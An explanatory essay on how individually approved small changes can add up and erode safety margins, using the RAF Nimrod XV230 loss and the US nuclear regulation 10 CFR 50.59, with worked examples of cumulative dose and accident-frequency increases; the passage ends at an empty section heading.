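# Cumulative small changes and the erosion of safety margins under change control

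## How separately approved changes add up

Change control is the set of rules that determine which changes people may make to an approved design, plant or document without new approval. An approval covers one version of a thing, but things change in use. A power station replaces its pumps, an airline fits different seats, or a manufacturer corrects the software in a heart monitor. If the regulator had to approve every such change, its staff would spend most of their time on changes that don't affect safety, and operators would put off repairs to avoid the wait.

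Regulators usually review one version thoroughly and approve it. That version, or a later one, becomes the baseline against which proposed changes are compared, and the choice between them matters a great deal. The rules then set a per-change threshold, the size of effect above which a single change needs approval. Below the threshold, the operator or manufacturer makes the change on its own authority and keeps a record. These rules are meant to protect the safety margin, the distance between the calculated or expected condition and the limit it must not pass. A pipe that runs at 60 bar and must never exceed 100 bar has a margin of 40 bar.

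The engineer who signs off a change looks only at that change, but the plant or aircraft has to operate with every change ever made to it. The combined effect can be unacceptable even when each change is acceptable on its own. Regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft and medical devices handle this problem differently. Companies that develop AI now face it when they revise the safety policies they wrote for themselves.

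### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over southern Afghanistan after taking on 22,000 lb of fuel from a tanker in flight. According to Defence Secretary Des Browne's statement to Parliament, which appears in BATTLESPACE Updates' *Parliamentary Questions* (2007), the crew had fire and smoke warnings about 90 seconds after refuelling, and a Harrier pilot saw the aircraft explode six minutes after that. All 14 people on board died.

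Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, led a two-year independent inquiry into the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he traced the loss to design flaws that the manufacturers introduced at three stages, in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

The 1969 flaw was the cross-feed duct, a pipe that Hawker Siddeley, the Nimrod's builder, fitted to carry hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could shut engines down and restart them in flight. According to a columnist for SPE, the Society of Petroleum Engineers, the duct ran through the bottom of the No. 7 tank dry bay, a compartment where leaked fuel could pool, and close to a tangle of fuel pipes with many couplings. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech to the offshore oil industry, put the temperature of the hot pipes at 400 degrees. That is hot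 enough to ignite jet fuel without a spark.

Around 1979 British Aerospace added the supplementary conditioning pack, an extra air-conditioning unit that ran on hot air from the cross-feed duct. This put more hot ducting near the fuel. It also seems to have exposed the fuel system to heat for longer. According to a post in *Nimrod Airworthiness*, a thread on a pilots' forum, the cross-feed duct had to carry hot air whenever the pack was running. A forum post is weak evidence, but the point follows from where the pack got its air. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel most probably ignited at the muff, an insulating sleeve on the pack's ducting.

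Air-to-air refuelling, which began as a wartime improvisation, changed where the Nimrod's fuel could go. According to the Avro Heritage Museum's *Falklands Crisis 1982 (1)*, the Ministry of Defence asked on 13 April 1982 how quickly the manufacturer could install a refuelling system, and a Nimrod with a refuelling probe was flying fourteen days later. British Aerospace fitted the permanent version in about 1989. The Nimrod's tanks had valves that released fuel when a tank was too full. On the ground, the SPE columnist explains, that fuel fell on the tarmac, but in flight it blew back along the side of the aircraft and some got in through gaps between the panels. Refuelling in the air also used higher pressure and a higher flow rate, which made overfilling and leaks from couplings more likely.

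The duct was hot enough to start a fire, the conditioning pack added to it and kept it hot, and refuelling in flight gave fuel a new route to it. Haddon-Cave concluded that the fuel most likely came from an overflow during refuelling, and next most likely from a leaking coupling in the dry bay. Browne told Parliament that the fuel probably touched the hot pipe at a gap between two types of insulation. An assessor who studied only the refuelling system would have found a valve that did its job by releasing fuel. The danger came from the equipment downstream of the valve, which was the work of a different team in a different decade.

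### Why the safety case missed it

The Nimrod's safety case covered the whole aircraft. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Regulations of September 2002 made one compulsory for military aircraft. BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, and the ministry's Nimrod project team compiled the Nimrod's between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* puts the cost at £400,000. Haddon-Cave called the safety case the best opportunity to catch flaws that had lain dormant for years.

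The fire hazard from the cross-feed and conditioning-pack ducting was recorded as H73. BAE Systems never properly assessed it. The company left 40% of all hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including H73, and gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. The project team then rated H73 "Tolerable", and QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. Haddon-Cave saw a shared assumption behind these failures that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and that the safety case was paperwork to confirm it.

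This hazard was also easy to miss for a technical reason. Jones and Wilson (2016), in *Guidance on the Conduct of Aircraft Zonal Hazard Analysis (ZHA)*, written at QinetiQ for the ministry, use the term "zonal hazard" for an unsafe interaction between systems caused by their relative positions. Most aircraft safety analysis starts from functions and examines what happens if, for example, a pump stops or a valve sticks. Such models often assume that the systems are independent, and they underestimate the risk when the systems are not. A slightly leaking fuel coupling and a very hot air duct can both be working more or less as intended, so the analyst has to know that they share a compartment to see the hazard. Jones and Wilson add that many aircraft entered service before zonal analysis was an established technique, and that later modifications may have invalidated the analyses that did exist.

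This is only a partial excuse, because the Nimrod safety case did include a zonal analysis. Jones and Wilson draw some basic advice from Haddon-Cave's criticisms of it. The people who inspect a compartment should also rate its risks, and they should record the equipment as they find it, including torn insulation. They should credit the aircraft with fire detection or suppression only if they have evidence that it is there. In his speech, Haddon-Cave noted that the fire on XV230 broke out where the crew could not reach it and no automatic suppression system covered it.

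FlightGlobal reported in 2007 that flight tests of another Nimrod variant, the AEW3, had revealed the hazard in the mid-1980s, and that the RAF took no corrective action on the MR2, the variant to which XV230 belonged. If these dates are right, the warning came before British Aerospace made the refuelling system permanent. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in preparation, a hot-air duct on Nimrod XV227 ruptured. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a wake-up call. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, people in the ministry tended to treat such incidents as one-offs and seldom looked for a pattern.

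### How far Nimrod is a case of drift

The accident is a good example of separate decisions combining, but a poorer one of small changes adding up. The extra air-conditioning system and the ability to refuel in flight were major modifications, and neither was passed off as minor. The design was also dangerous from the beginning, because a leaking coupling and the original duct were enough to cause a fire without any later modification. Army Technology reported that George Baber, who had led the ministry's project team, told the inquest that putting fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot air pipe was a "fundamental design flaw". The ministry also had no single outside regulator to satisfy. The Military Aviation Authority dates from 2010, and DE&S's *Remembering Nimrod XV230* counts it among the most significant outcomes of the inquiry.

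The fuel leaks are one of two other parts of the story that come closer to real drift. The Nimrod had more than 400 fuel couplings, each with a rubber-like seal, and occasional leaks were routine, so a mechanic who replaced one seal had no reason for alarm. The SPE columnist gives the rate as 0.5 leaks per thousand flying hours in 1980 and 3.5 in 2000. This sevenfold increase went largely unnoticed because nobody analysed the maintenance records for trends.

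The other is the organisation that was supposed to keep the aircraft airworthy. In a chapter of his review, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, Haddon-Cave counts some twenty reorganisations and savings programmes in the ministry after a defence review in 1998, and asks what their cumulative effect was. During this period the ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer RAF, let full airworthiness audits lapse, and removed a senior tier from the chain through which it delegated responsibility for airworthiness. Haddon-Cave grants that reform of defence procurement was overdue and that much in the 1998 review was valuable, but he criticises the combined effect of the changes. The RAF's own airworthiness reviewers had warned in 1998 that shrinking resources conflicted with the demands of keeping an old aircraft flying, and officials had dismissed the warning as "crew-room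 level, emotive comment".

### Four ways a sum escapes notice

Suppose that the pipe from the beginning starts at 60 bar, has a limit of 100, and comes under a rule that any change of more than 5 bar needs approval. (All the figures for this pipe are invented.)

The total is easiest to overlook when many changes each have an effect below the threshold. Ten increases of 4 bar take the pipe from 60 to 100 bar, and none of them needs approval. The threshold was a sensible limit on the size of a single change, but nobody had limited the number of changes. Increases can add up in a similar way at nuclear plants in the United States, where operators compare each increase in a calculated accident dose with a tenth of the margin remaining below the limit.

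A moving baseline also hides the total, because people update it after each change and compare the next change only with the latest version. Similarly, an editor who checks each edition of a safety manual only against the one before will never compare the tenth edition with the first. By the tenth change to the pipe, the baseline is 96 bar, and the nine earlier changes count as normal. The alternative is a fixed baseline, which stays the same until a full review replaces it. Moving baselines are still useful, because an engineer has to know how a change will behave in the plant as it is now, and a description of the plant as it was in 1975 will not help much with that. Moving baselines do harm when people consult only the current version.

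The Nimrod's problem was an interaction between changes: one team lengthened the time that a duct was hot, and another gave fuel a way to reach it. In such cases, even carefully adding the separate effects gives the wrong answer. Suppose that the risk of fire is proportional to the share of flying time for which the duct is hot, multiplied by the rate at which fuel reaches the bay. One modification doubles the hot time, which alone would raise the risk by 100%. Another triples the rate at which fuel reaches the bay, which alone would raise it by 200%. Adding both increases to the original risk gives four times that risk, but the true figure is six times, because the effects multiply. If no fuel had reached the bay before, the first assessor would have correctly calculated no increase.

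The last way is a change to the method of measurement. Suppose a new computer model puts the pressure in the pipe at 85 bar where the old one gave 95, although the pipe itself has not changed. The new model may well be better, since engineers often build caution into a rough method and can remove some of it when they have a more exact one. The designers then use eight of those ten bar for something else, which brings the new model's figure to 93. Anyone who compares this with the old model's 95 will see a small improvement, when the pressure may have risen by 8 bar. To find the effect of the design change, engineers have to calculate the pressure before and after it by the same method.

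Assessing the wrong quantity can do as much damage as changing the method. According to the SPE columnist, the steady pressure in the Nimrod's fuel system during air-to-air refuelling was 30 to 40 pounds per square inch, well within the system's rating. But closing valves sent surges through the pipes, and later modelling suggests these may have exceeded the 110 pounds per square inch the couplings were designed for. Nobody attempted a surge analysis until after the accident.

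Cumulative assessment and fixed caps both address the total effect of small changes directly. Cumulative assessment means judging the combined effect of all changes made since the baseline. With a fixed baseline of 60 bar and the same threshold of 5 bar, the second change to the pipe already needs approval, because the two changes together add 8 bar. The fixed baseline and the combined effect are both necessary. An assessor who compares each change separately with the original pipe will approve all ten, because each one is below the threshold. A fixed cap is a limit that the total may not exceed without approval. If the regulator sets the cap at 80 bar, the operator can make five changes without approval but needs it for the sixth.

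Of the two, the cap is much easier to administer because the operator needs only the current figure and no history. But it depends entirely on that figure. A more generous calculation method creates room under the cap without making the pipe safer, and a cap on steady pressure would not have protected the Nimrod's couplings. The only real remedy for interactions is a cumulative assessment that analyses the whole system afresh, as the Nimrod safety case should have done.

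### Two theories of drift, and a doubt

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, offered an explanation in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) for why small changes push in the same direction, when random ones might largely offset each other. He pictured work as taking place within three boundaries, which mark bankruptcy, unbearable workload and accidents. Managers push away from bankruptcy by asking for efficiency, and workers push away from overload by finding easier ways to do the job. Both pressures are constant, and both move the work towards the accident boundary, which is much harder to see than a budget or a tired crew. Layers of protection make this worse in one respect, because a person who weakens one layer notices no effect as long as the others hold. How close anyone is to the boundary also depends on what people elsewhere are doing to the other layers at the same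 time. On this account, many people adapting sensibly to local pressures can together bring about an accident without anyone making a reckless decision.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the American sociologist Diane Vaughan examined how the people involved come to see the situation as normal. She studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The rubber O-rings that sealed these joints had come back damaged from earlier flights, which the design did not allow for. Each time, engineers treated the damage as a possible danger, analysed it, found reasons to regard it as an acceptable risk, and recorded that judgement. The shuttle flew again and returned safely, and the damage they had accepted became the standard for judging the next case. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, and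 found that the engineers and managers were mostly following the rules. In the terms used above, their baseline for what counted as an anomaly was moving. Haddon-Cave used Vaughan's phrase for the Nimrod's fuel leaks.

A serious criticism of such theories is that their evidence comes from accidents. An investigator who knows the outcome can nearly always find a trail of small compromises leading to it. The SPE columnist was startled to read in Vaughan's own book that the same search might find just as much in an organisation that had no accident. In his paraphrase, someone who studies the engineering organisation behind a failed project will find chaos, with outdated drawings and problems that nobody passed on, and someone who studies a successful project will find the same. If that is right, finding drift does little to predict which organisation is about to have a disaster, and people can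 blame drift after any accident.

The criticism weakens the Nimrod evidence about reorganisations more than the evidence about the leak rate. Plenty of ministries and companies reorganise constantly and lose no aircraft. But an engineer in 2000 could have compared the leak rate of 3.5 with the 1980 figure of 0.5 and asked for an explanation, without knowing what would happen six years later.

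## Nuclear plants: how 10 CFR 50.59 judges each change

The operator of a nuclear plant in the United States holds a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and this licensee makes changes to the plant throughout its life. Since 1962 a federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, has determined which changes need the NRC's approval first. The NRC rewrote the regulation in 1999 and explained its choices in *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999). That version was still in force in July 2026, when the NRC proposed to amend it.

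The regulation depends on one document, the final safety analysis report (FSAR). An applicant for an operating license writes it to describe the plant and to show by analysis that the plant can withstand a set of postulated accidents. The limits that matter most immediately for public safety go into the technical specifications, which are part of the license and which the licensee can never change without approval. Section 50.59 covers the rest of what the FSAR describes.

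### What a licensee may change

Many alterations don't count as changes, so licensees can screen them out before the approval test. Under the 1999 definition, a change is a modification, addition or removal that affects a design function, how the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. A licensee can't screen out an alteration just because the FSAR doesn't mention the part. The NRC gives the example of a pump's bearings. An FSAR may never mention them, but it does describe what the pump must do, so a licensee who fits different bearings has to ask whether they affect the pump. Taking a component out of service for maintenance isn't a change, though the NRC noted that leaving it out for a long time has much the same effect as removing it permanently.

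If an alteration counts as a change, the licensee checks it against eight criteria in paragraph (c)(2). The licensee must obtain a license amendment before making a change that would:

- (i) cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident previously evaluated in the FSAR;
- (ii) cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that a structure, system or component important to safety will malfunction;
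- (iii) cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of an accident previously evaluated;
- (iv) cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction;
- (v) create the possibility of an accident of a different type from any in the FSAR;
- (vi) create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result from any in the FSAR;
- (vii) exceed or alter a design basis limit for a fission product barrier, meaning the fuel cladding, the reactor coolant system or the containment;
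- (viii) depart from a method of evaluation that the FSAR describes and that the licensee used to establish the design bases or in the safety analyses.

A change that meets any one of these criteria requires approval, but that doesn't mean the change is dangerous. The old rule called such a change an "unreviewed safety question", and the NRC dropped the term because people confused the need for a review with a finding about safety.

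### From any increase to a minimal one

Before 1999, a licensee needed approval for a change if the probability or consequences of an accident or malfunction "may be increased". Read literally, this covered any possible increase, however small. Licensees and inspectors read it differently. In 1997 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, submitted a guide, NEI 96-07, that let licensees disregard an increase too small to distinguish from the uncertainty in the estimate. According to NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1998), the proposal that preceded the new rule, the agency replied in January 1998 that parts of the guide were unacceptable under the existing regulation. The disagreement had already led to disputed inspection findings.

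The new wording, "more than a minimal increase", settled the matter largely in the industry's favour. The NRC reasoned that strict reading had imposed a significant burden with no clear benefit to safety. It also argued that a minimal increase in accident frequency, the likelihood of equipment failure or radiation dose could not have altered its decision to license a plant. When it licensed the plants, it had sorted accidents into broad classes of frequency, generally assumed that equipment would fail without estimating how often, and set the dose limits conservatively. The agency also intended "minimal" to stay well below "significant", the threshold it uses under 10 CFR 50.92 to decide whether it must complete any hearing before it issues an amendment.

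This is a good argument about one change, but it doesn't carry over to a long series.

The 1999 revision also removed the criterion that referred directly to safety margins. The old rule required approval if a change reduced "the margin of safety as defined in the basis for any technical specification", but no regulation defined that margin. The NRC considered requiring approval for any change to the inputs behind the technical specifications, but rejected this as too restrictive because a plant often has other margins that can absorb a change to one input. Many commenters wanted the NRC to delete the criterion without replacing it. The NRC declined, partly because technical specifications vary between plants, and looked for a criterion that would protect the important margins without naming them.

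Sixty organisations and individuals commented on the proposal, including 35 utilities with power reactors and six individuals. Forty commenters endorsed the Nuclear Energy Institute's comments. The new rule was to take effect 90 days after the NRC issued guidance, which it published as *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2000).

### What counts as minimal

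The standard is qualitative, and a licensee need not calculate anything unless it chooses to argue with numbers.

The NRC asks whether any discernible effect on accident frequency is attributable to the change. The accident must also stay in its FSAR frequency class, but that isn't sufficient because the classes are wide. One class, for example, contains events expected about once a year, and another contains accidents that are not expected during the plant's life but are credible enough to design against.

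To judge whether a change makes a malfunction more likely, the licensee can mostly rely on the design rules. If the equipment still meets its requirements for earthquakes, wind and so on, the likelihood of malfunction has not risen more than minimally. Replacing a motor-operated valve with an air-operated one normally passes this test, as does adding a drain line with proper isolation. A change does not pass if it pushes the stress in a pipe above the value allowed by the engineering code or breaks a commitment to keep redundant equipment separate. The NRC warned in particular about connecting two redundant trains of equipment without suitable isolation, because one fault could then affect both.

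"Consequences" means radiation doses, including doses to operators in the control room. For increases in dose, the NRC did set a numerical threshold of one tenth of the margin remaining below the regulatory limit.

### The baseline is the plant as it now stands

A licensee compares each change with the "FSAR (as updated)", so the result depends on what that version includes. Licensees of power reactors must update the report periodically. In 1999 the NRC added that, for the purposes of 50.59, the report also includes any revisions needed because of changes made since the last update. If a licensee made a change last month on its own authority that requires a revision to the FSAR, that change is already part of the baseline for this month's changes.

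The agency states the principle most clearly for non-power reactors, such as those used for research, whose licensees don't have to submit updates. They must still make sure that changes are "judged with respect to the existing facility", not the facility the FSAR described at licensing. The paperwork differs for power reactors, but Section 50.59 uses a moving baseline for them too.

The NRC wanted decisions to rest on the most accurate and complete description of the plant. Two commenters worried that they would have to search past evaluations for the most conservative result and use it as the baseline. The NRC replied that the rule did not require this. If an earlier change had not affected the accuracy of the FSAR, nobody needed to examine it.

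As a result, a licensee can follow 50.59 correctly for decades without ever comparing the plant with the one the NRC first licensed. The agency's description of the rule's purpose shifted a little in this direction. In 1998 the NRC wrote that changes should maintain the level of safety documented in the "original licensing basis". In the final rule a year later, it wrote of maintaining "acceptable levels of safety" as documented in the safety analysis report. One phrase is weak evidence, but the second version fits a rule that allows small increases and then updates the baseline.

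The baseline is still a document, which gives some protection against changes that nobody decided on. If a licensee discovers that the plant doesn't match its FSAR, the NRC calls the difference a "de facto" change and may treat it as a violation. To keep the plant as found, the licensee must treat the difference as a proposed change to the FSAR and obtain any necessary approval before closing the issue. Gradual wear or an undocumented repair therefore doesn't automatically become the new baseline. But this protection depends on somebody noticing the mismatch, and the rising rate of fuel leaks on the Nimrod went largely unnoticed for twenty years.

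The baseline does not move, however, when the safety analysis uses a bounding assumption, a value deliberately worse than the real one, as many do. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analysis assumes a valve takes ten seconds to close, when the actual valve takes six. The licensee could fit a valve that takes seven seconds, and later one that takes eight, and the NRC would see no increase in consequences, because the comparison is with the ten seconds in the analysis. Each replacement reduces the real margin, but the licensee can't go past ten seconds without redoing the analysis.

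### How far a long series can go

The NRC knew about the danger of accumulation when it proposed the rule change. It wrote in 1998 that too high a threshold "could lead to erosion of safety margins without NRC review", particularly through the cumulative effect of more than one change. But licensees and staff would waste time on inconsequential changes if the threshold were too low. The agency presented "minimal" as the balance between the two.

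The final rule provides some protection against accumulation. However many changes a licensee makes, the plant must still meet the regulatory limits, the engineering codes that the licensee has committed to follow and the NRC's general design criteria. The permitted increase in a calculated dose also shrinks as the dose approaches its limit. Where a limit is a number, such as the allowable stress in a pipe, these requirements effectively prevent a series of small changes from exceeding it.

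Accident frequency has no comparable limit, only the broad frequency classes. The November 2000 revision of NEI 96-07 gives numerical guides for licensees who calculate the effect of a change. It treats an increase of up to 10% in the frequency of an accident as minimal, and it requires approval if the likelihood that an individual component will malfunction more than doubles.

Because the baseline moves, repeated increases compound. After eight increases of 10% each, an accident is 2.1 times as frequent as at the start, and after 25 it is nearly eleven times as frequent. An accident originally expected once in 10,000 years would then be expected about once in 920 years. It would still not be expected during the life of a plant, so it could well remain in the same class, in which case the test of class would not have stopped the series.

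The guide for equipment allows a much faster rise, because each change can double the chance of failure. A component that fails once in 10,000 demands would fail about once in 312 after five doublings, and about once in ten after ten. It's hard to believe a real plant would get that far, since the component still has to meet its design requirements and routine tests would reveal so many failures. A doubling can also bring the change under another criterion if it raises the frequency of an accident by more than 10%. These separate checks might stop the rise, but the factor of two alone doesn't limit the total.

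Increases too small to detect are harder to deal with. The passage that the NRC accepted from the original NEI 96-07 lets a licensee treat a change as causing no increase when there is "no clear trend" towards a higher probability. That is sensible for a single change, because there is nothing to measure, but a trend may become clear only when someone looks at many changes together. If each of twenty changes raised a frequency by an undetectable 5%, the combined increase would be 165%, even though the licensee had correctly recorded no discernible increase for each change.

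### Changes made together

Some changes belong together. A larger pump may need more cooling water, so the licensee also has to alter the cooling system. Evaluating either change alone would mean assessing a plant configuration that the licensee doesn't intend to operate. Several commenters in 1998 asked the NRC to let licensees evaluate changes collectively when one change makes another necessary, when the changes together address one design or operating problem, or when they are otherwise parts of a single project.

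The NRC had been reluctant to let licensees evaluate changes together because a good change could hide a bad one. Suppose a licensee installs a better valve, which makes an accident 20% less frequent, and also tests other equipment less often, which makes the same accident 20% more frequent. The combined effect is a slightly lower frequency, so neither change would need approval if they were evaluated together. But the reduced testing clearly exceeds the 10% guide when evaluated separately, and the NRC gets to review it.

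Separate evaluation has the opposite weakness. Two changes that each add 8% both pass, though together they add almost 17%. A licensee free to choose would do best to group changes that offset each other and separate changes that add up. To serve as a cumulative assessment, a rule would therefore have to require grouping for changes that add up, not merely permit it.

The NRC agreed with many of the commenters' ideas but did not go that far. It said that its new treatment of methods, inputs and plant changes had removed much of its concern, and it left the details to guidance. The revised NEI 96-07 includes the first two of the three grounds for linking changes. Licensees screen changes without such a link separately, even if they make them at the same time.

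The moving baseline helps to catch interactions between changes, because an engineer who evaluates the second change has to consider the plant as the first one left it. On the Nimrod, this would have meant evaluating air-to-air refuelling on an aircraft that already had the extra hot-air ducting, and asking where released fuel could go. The criterion on new types of accident is less helpful here than it looks, because the NRC excludes accidents that could happen only through multiple independent failures. A hazard that requires a leak in one system and damaged insulation on another could therefore fall outside the criterion, even if separate modifications had brought the two systems close together.

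### Changing the analysis instead of the plant

A licensee can also gain room below a limit by recalculating. In the invented pipe example, a new model put the pressure at 85 bar instead of 95, against a limit of 100. If that pipe were in a nuclear plant, a modification that added eight bar would raise the pressure calculated by the old method to 103 bar, and the licensee would need approval. Without a control on methods, the licensee could adopt the new model, update the FSAR, and later make the same modification at a calculated 93 bar.

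In 1999 the NRC gave this sequence as its reason for treating a change of method as a change to the facility, even when the hardware stays the same. Criterion (viii) requires approval for a departure from a method in the FSAR, with two exceptions. A licensee may alter an element of a method if the results are "conservative or essentially the same". "Conservative" here means that the new results show less margin than the old ones. A licensee may also switch to a different method, even one that shows more margin, if the NRC has already approved that method for the intended application.

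In a February 1997 paper, NRC staff had already insisted that licensees use the same method to analyse the plant before and after a change. The staff expected new methods to predict a plant's response more accurately as knowledge and computing power grew, but a licensee could use a new method for these analyses only if it was valid, for example because the NRC had approved it.

The words "essentially the same" leave a small gap. Because the comparison is with the FSAR as updated, a licensee who revises a method several times, with results each time very close to the last, may end up some distance from the method the NRC first reviewed. This gap is much narrower than the one that criterion (viii) closes, and the NRC intended to allow "only a small degree of flexibility" when results move in the less cautious direction.

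### The proposals of 2026

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale (Executive Order 14300). Some new reactors already have an alternative to the 50.59 criteria. In June 2026, the NRC issued guide RG 1.261, which endorses another Nuclear Energy Institute method, NEI 22-05, as an acceptable substitute (NRC, 2026). According to the NRC's draft of the guide, *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation*, the method is for facilities that also followed the institute's newer guides, NEI 18-04 and NEI 21-07.

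On 16 July 2026, the NRC proposed amending 50.59 itself in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. The first of the proposal's two parts would let licensees use a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that estimates how often different combinations of failures would lead to an accident, to show that an increase in accident frequency or equipment malfunction is minimal. This would be optional and would leave the other six criteria in place. Licensees could use only a model that fully covers the change and that the NRC has found acceptable in an earlier application. The change would also have to preserve safety margins and defence in depth, which means having several independent layers of protection.

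The agency refused a similar request in 1999, saying that 50.59 concerns the accidents a plant is designed to withstand, while the risk figures that commenters wanted to borrow from Regulatory Guide 1.174 also cover more severe accidents. It now argues that risk models have matured and can reveal vulnerabilities that the traditional analysis misses.

*Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the NRC's independent advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, gives the numbers. A single change must add less than 5 in 10 million per year to the core damage frequency (the estimated frequency of accidents that severely damage the reactor's fuel) and less than a tenth of that to the frequency of a large early release of radioactivity. The process also limits "cumulative risk" to less than 1 in 10,000 per year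 for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release.

The limit on cumulative risk would give accident frequency a numerical limit, which it now lacks, but a plant could make many changes before reaching it. If the limit applies to the plant's total risk, a plant that starts with a core damage frequency of 2 in 100,000 per year could make about 160 changes of nearly the maximum size before reaching the limit, and its estimated core damage frequency would by then have risen fivefold. If the limit applies only to the sum of the changes, the plant could make about 200.

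Like any fixed cap, this one depends on the figure compared with it. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards mentioned concerns about the quality of the risk models, their uncertainties and the effect of updating a model after the NRC has approved the licensing baseline, but it also cited decades of experience with the models.

The second part of the proposal would relax the control on methods. A licensee could change a method in the FSAR without a separate review if it followed a programme for verifying and validating its models and quantifying their uncertainty. The NRC would have to approve the programme for that specific method, and the new method would have to meet the programme's credibility criteria. The NRC argues that the present rule discourages licensees from replacing decades-old calculations with more accurate ones, because each replacement can require an amendment.

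That is a reasonable complaint, and an approved programme is a far stricter control than the licensee's own judgement. But the NRC also writes that the new licensing basis would focus more on how licensees select and apply methods, and less on the "inherent conservatisms" of a specific method. In 1999 it gave the conservatism of its design and analysis requirements as a reason why minimal increases were harmless. That justification becomes weaker if more exact methods remove some of the conservatism and licensees then use the resulting room to change the plant. Comparing each change by the same method before and after would still measure that change correctly, but would not show how much of the original conservatism remained.

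The committee supported the rulemaking in general but was concerned about the combined effect of so many amendments drafted so quickly. It advised the staff to use the comment period to look for gaps, contradictions and "adverse interactions" between them.

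## A worked example: the ten per cent rule for accident doses

Four of the eight criteria in 10 CFR 50.59 depend on whether an increase is "minimal". For the two on accident frequency and equipment malfunctions, this is mostly a matter of judgement. For the two on accident doses, the NRC tied "minimal" to a formula, and the dose limits are also numerical, so one can calculate how far a series of permitted changes could raise the doses.

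To get these doses, the licensee assumes an accident, such as damage to a fuel assembly during handling, and calculates the radiation dose, in rem, to an imaginary person at the site boundary or to the operators in the control room. Under the regulations that the NRC cited in 1999, the person at the site boundary may receive at most 25 rem to the whole body and 300 rem to the thyroid, the gland that absorbs radioactive iodine. The limit for the control room is 5 rem to the whole body.

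The Standard Review Plan, the handbook that NRC staff use to review applications, gives lower guideline values for accidents that are more likely than the worst ones. The values are 75 rem to the thyroid for a fuel handling accident and 30 rem for a ruptured steam generator tube. Some commenters objected to the use of these guidelines because they aren't regulations.

### The rule and the NRC's examples

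An increase in dose is minimal only if it passes two tests. It must be no larger than 10% of the distance between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit, and the new dose must not exceed the guideline value for that accident. The NRC gave these examples, in which all the doses are to the thyroid except those in the control room:

| Accident | Dose before and after (rem) | Increase (rem) | 10% of remaining margin (rem) | Guideline value (rem) | Needs approval? |
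|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel handling | 50 to 70 | 20 | 25 | 75 | No |
| Steam generator tube rupture | 25 to 29 | 4 | 27.5 | 30 | No |
| Fuel handling | 25 to 65 | 40 | 27.5 | 75 | Yes |
| Loss of coolant (control room) | 4 to 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | None given | Yes |

A change that raises the fuel handling dose to 65 rem needs approval here, while one that raises it to 70 doesn't, because the change to 65 is a much bigger increase. In the control room example, an increase of only half a rem needs approval, even though the result is still below the limit, because it would use half of the operators' 1 rem margin. The 10% test hardly matters in the tube rupture example, because it would allow an increase of 27.5 rem and the guideline leaves room for only 5.

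The NRC had proposed three ways to define a minimal increase in dose, and most commenters preferred the 10% rule. Some thought a licensee should need approval only at the limit, and another suggestion was to allow an increase of 20% of the remaining distance to it. A 20% rule would have permitted the change from 25 to 65 rem, because it would have allowed an increase of up to 55 rem. The NRC accepted that a plant far from the limit can absorb a larger increase without undermining the decision to license it. It refused to let licensees go all the way to the limit without approval, because it wanted the chance to confirm their review of a change before they made it.

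### Ten per cent, again and again

Suppose that a licensee makes one change after another, and each uses the whole 10%. The example is hypothetical. Real changes often have no effect on accident doses, or lower them, and few would use the full allowance.

The plant starts at 25 rem to the thyroid, which is 275 rem below the limit of 300. The first change can add 27.5 rem and bring the dose to 52.5, which is also the figure that the NRC gives for an accident without a guideline value of its own. The remaining margin is now 247.5 rem, so the second change can add 24.75. Each full step leaves nine tenths of the margin that was there before it, so the dose in rem after n steps is:

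300 − 275 × 0.9ⁿ

That gives 52.5 rem after one step, 77.25 after two and 99.5 after three. After seven steps the dose is about 168 rem and just over half of the original margin has gone. After 22 steps it is about 273 rem and more than nine tenths of the margin has gone.

The dose never reaches 300 rem, because each change can use at most a tenth of the remaining margin. With a constant allowance of 27.5 rem, ten changes would reach the limit. The shrinking allowance also makes this rule safer than the industry's 10% guide for accident frequency, under which the increases compound.

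But the rule does little to protect the margin when the dose is well below the limit. A licensee can't go from 25 to 65 rem in one step without approval, but could get there with two changes of 20 rem each. The allowed increase is 27.5 rem for the first change, which takes the dose to 45 rem, and 25.5 rem for the second. This can happen without anyone gaming the rule, because the two changes could be unrelated projects several years apart. In the control room, seven changes that each use the full allowance would raise the dose from 4 rem to about 4.52 rem, slightly above the dose that needed approval when reached in a single change.

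This may matter even while the dose stays below a limit that the NRC chose conservatively, because the NRC itself argued for reviewing changes before the dose reaches the limit. In a series of minimal increases, the licensee documents and reports the steps, but the NRC checks none of them in advance.

Under the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000), the final draft of the revised NEI 96-07, the rule also uses the doses the licensee calculates, even if the NRC made an independent calculation when it reviewed the plant. If the licensee's method underestimates the dose, the error can carry through every later step.

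### Where the guideline value stops the series

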